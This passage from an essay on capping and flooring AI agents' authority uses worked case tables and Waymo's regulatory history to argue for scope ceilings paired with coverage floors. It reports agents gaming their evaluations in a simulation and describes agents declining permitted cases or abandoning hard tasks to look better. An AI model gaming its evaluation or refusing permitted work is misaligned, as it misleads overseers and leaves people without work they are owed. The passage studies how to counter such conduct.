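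Whether a cap on earned authority makes real agents safer remains untested. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) comes closest, with a simulation of a system that adjusts an agent's computing budget, permissions and checks according to its verified results. Over simulated workloads of 3,000 tasks, the whole system cut the rate at which agents gamed their evaluation from 33.3 to 11.5 percent, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of limiting authority. Su also ran 240 trials with real language models, which tested persuasive prompts and larger computing budgets rather than a cap on authority.

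### What ceilings cost

A ceiling wastes a system's ability if the system improves enough to handle cases above it. Suppose System A improves until it gets 95 percent of the 300 very hard cases right, while reviewers still get 80 percent. At a penalty of 3, sending those cases to people would lose 0.6 points per case, or 180 points in every 1,000 cases, before counting the reviewers' time. The loss could grow quickly. If the length of the tasks that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, a ceiling based on task length would be about ten times too low after a year.

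This is a good reason to revise ceilings often, but people can find out whether a ceiling is too low without removing it. They can collect hidden answers above the ceiling, as in the audits described earlier, or let the system work there under close supervision. Waymo kept testing its cars on freeways after the pause, with specialists behind the wheel. The results of such tests can support a higher limit without putting passengers in a car that nobody is ready to take over.

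People may also set limits badly. In hindsight, an earlier limit on Waymo's freeway driving was eased too soon. California imposed it in May 2026 after similar incidents. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed service from late July, but by November its cars were again entering construction zones.

A precise condition for raising a ceiling would help. The DMV will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A regulator could specify how many supervised encounters a company must complete without a failure, such as about 3,000 construction zones to support a claim that its cars fail in fewer than one in 1,000. The count should start again after any major change to the software, because the new version may behave differently. Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, making a similar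 point about Waymo's whole record.

A different problem is that nobody may revise the ceilings, which a review date and a named person in charge would make less likely. Shyanming would record each change and the reason for it, as a company might when it gives an employee access to critical systems. Anyone could lower a ceiling in an emergency, but raising it would take evidence and a decision by the person responsible. That person shouldn't gain from a higher ceiling or a better score for the system.

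### Why a ceiling needs a floor

A ceiling doesn't stop a system from refusing cases it is allowed to take. System B is allowed to take 700 cases and can still decline 500 of them. Sato's draft has a similar gap, because an agent that chooses to end a session without reaching its goal gets a neutral mark for effectiveness. An agent could also avoid the difficult part of a permitted task by choosing a safer, less valuable action, as in the trilemma described earlier.

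The remedy is a coverage floor that applies only to cases below the ceiling. The next table assumes that B would get 69 percent of the moderately hard cases right and 45 percent of the very hard ones, and that it can't tell the two kinds apart.

| Limits on B | Cases answered | Right | Wrong | Very hard cases attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 196 | 4 | 0 |
| Ceiling only | 200 | 196 | 4 | 0 |
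| Floor of 70% of all cases, no ceiling | 700 | 496 | 204 | about 188 |
| Ceiling, with a floor of 100% below it | 700 | 541 | 159 | 0 |

The ceiling alone changes nothing, because B was already avoiding the cases that the ceiling forbids. The floor alone makes B attempt very hard cases, which it usually gets wrong. With both limits, B gives as many answers as with the floor alone but gets 45 more of them right, and people handle all the very hard cases.

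A floor of 100 percent would leave B no room to decline a case for a good reason, so a lower floor is usually better in practice. The floor also has to suit the number of cases reviewers can handle. With a 90 percent floor, B could decline 70 of the 700 permitted cases, and another 300 would go to reviewers because of the scope ceiling. A team with time for 300 reviews would leave up to 70 cases unanswered. The operator would have to hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases, because raising the ceiling to save reviewers' time would give B the cases it is worst at.
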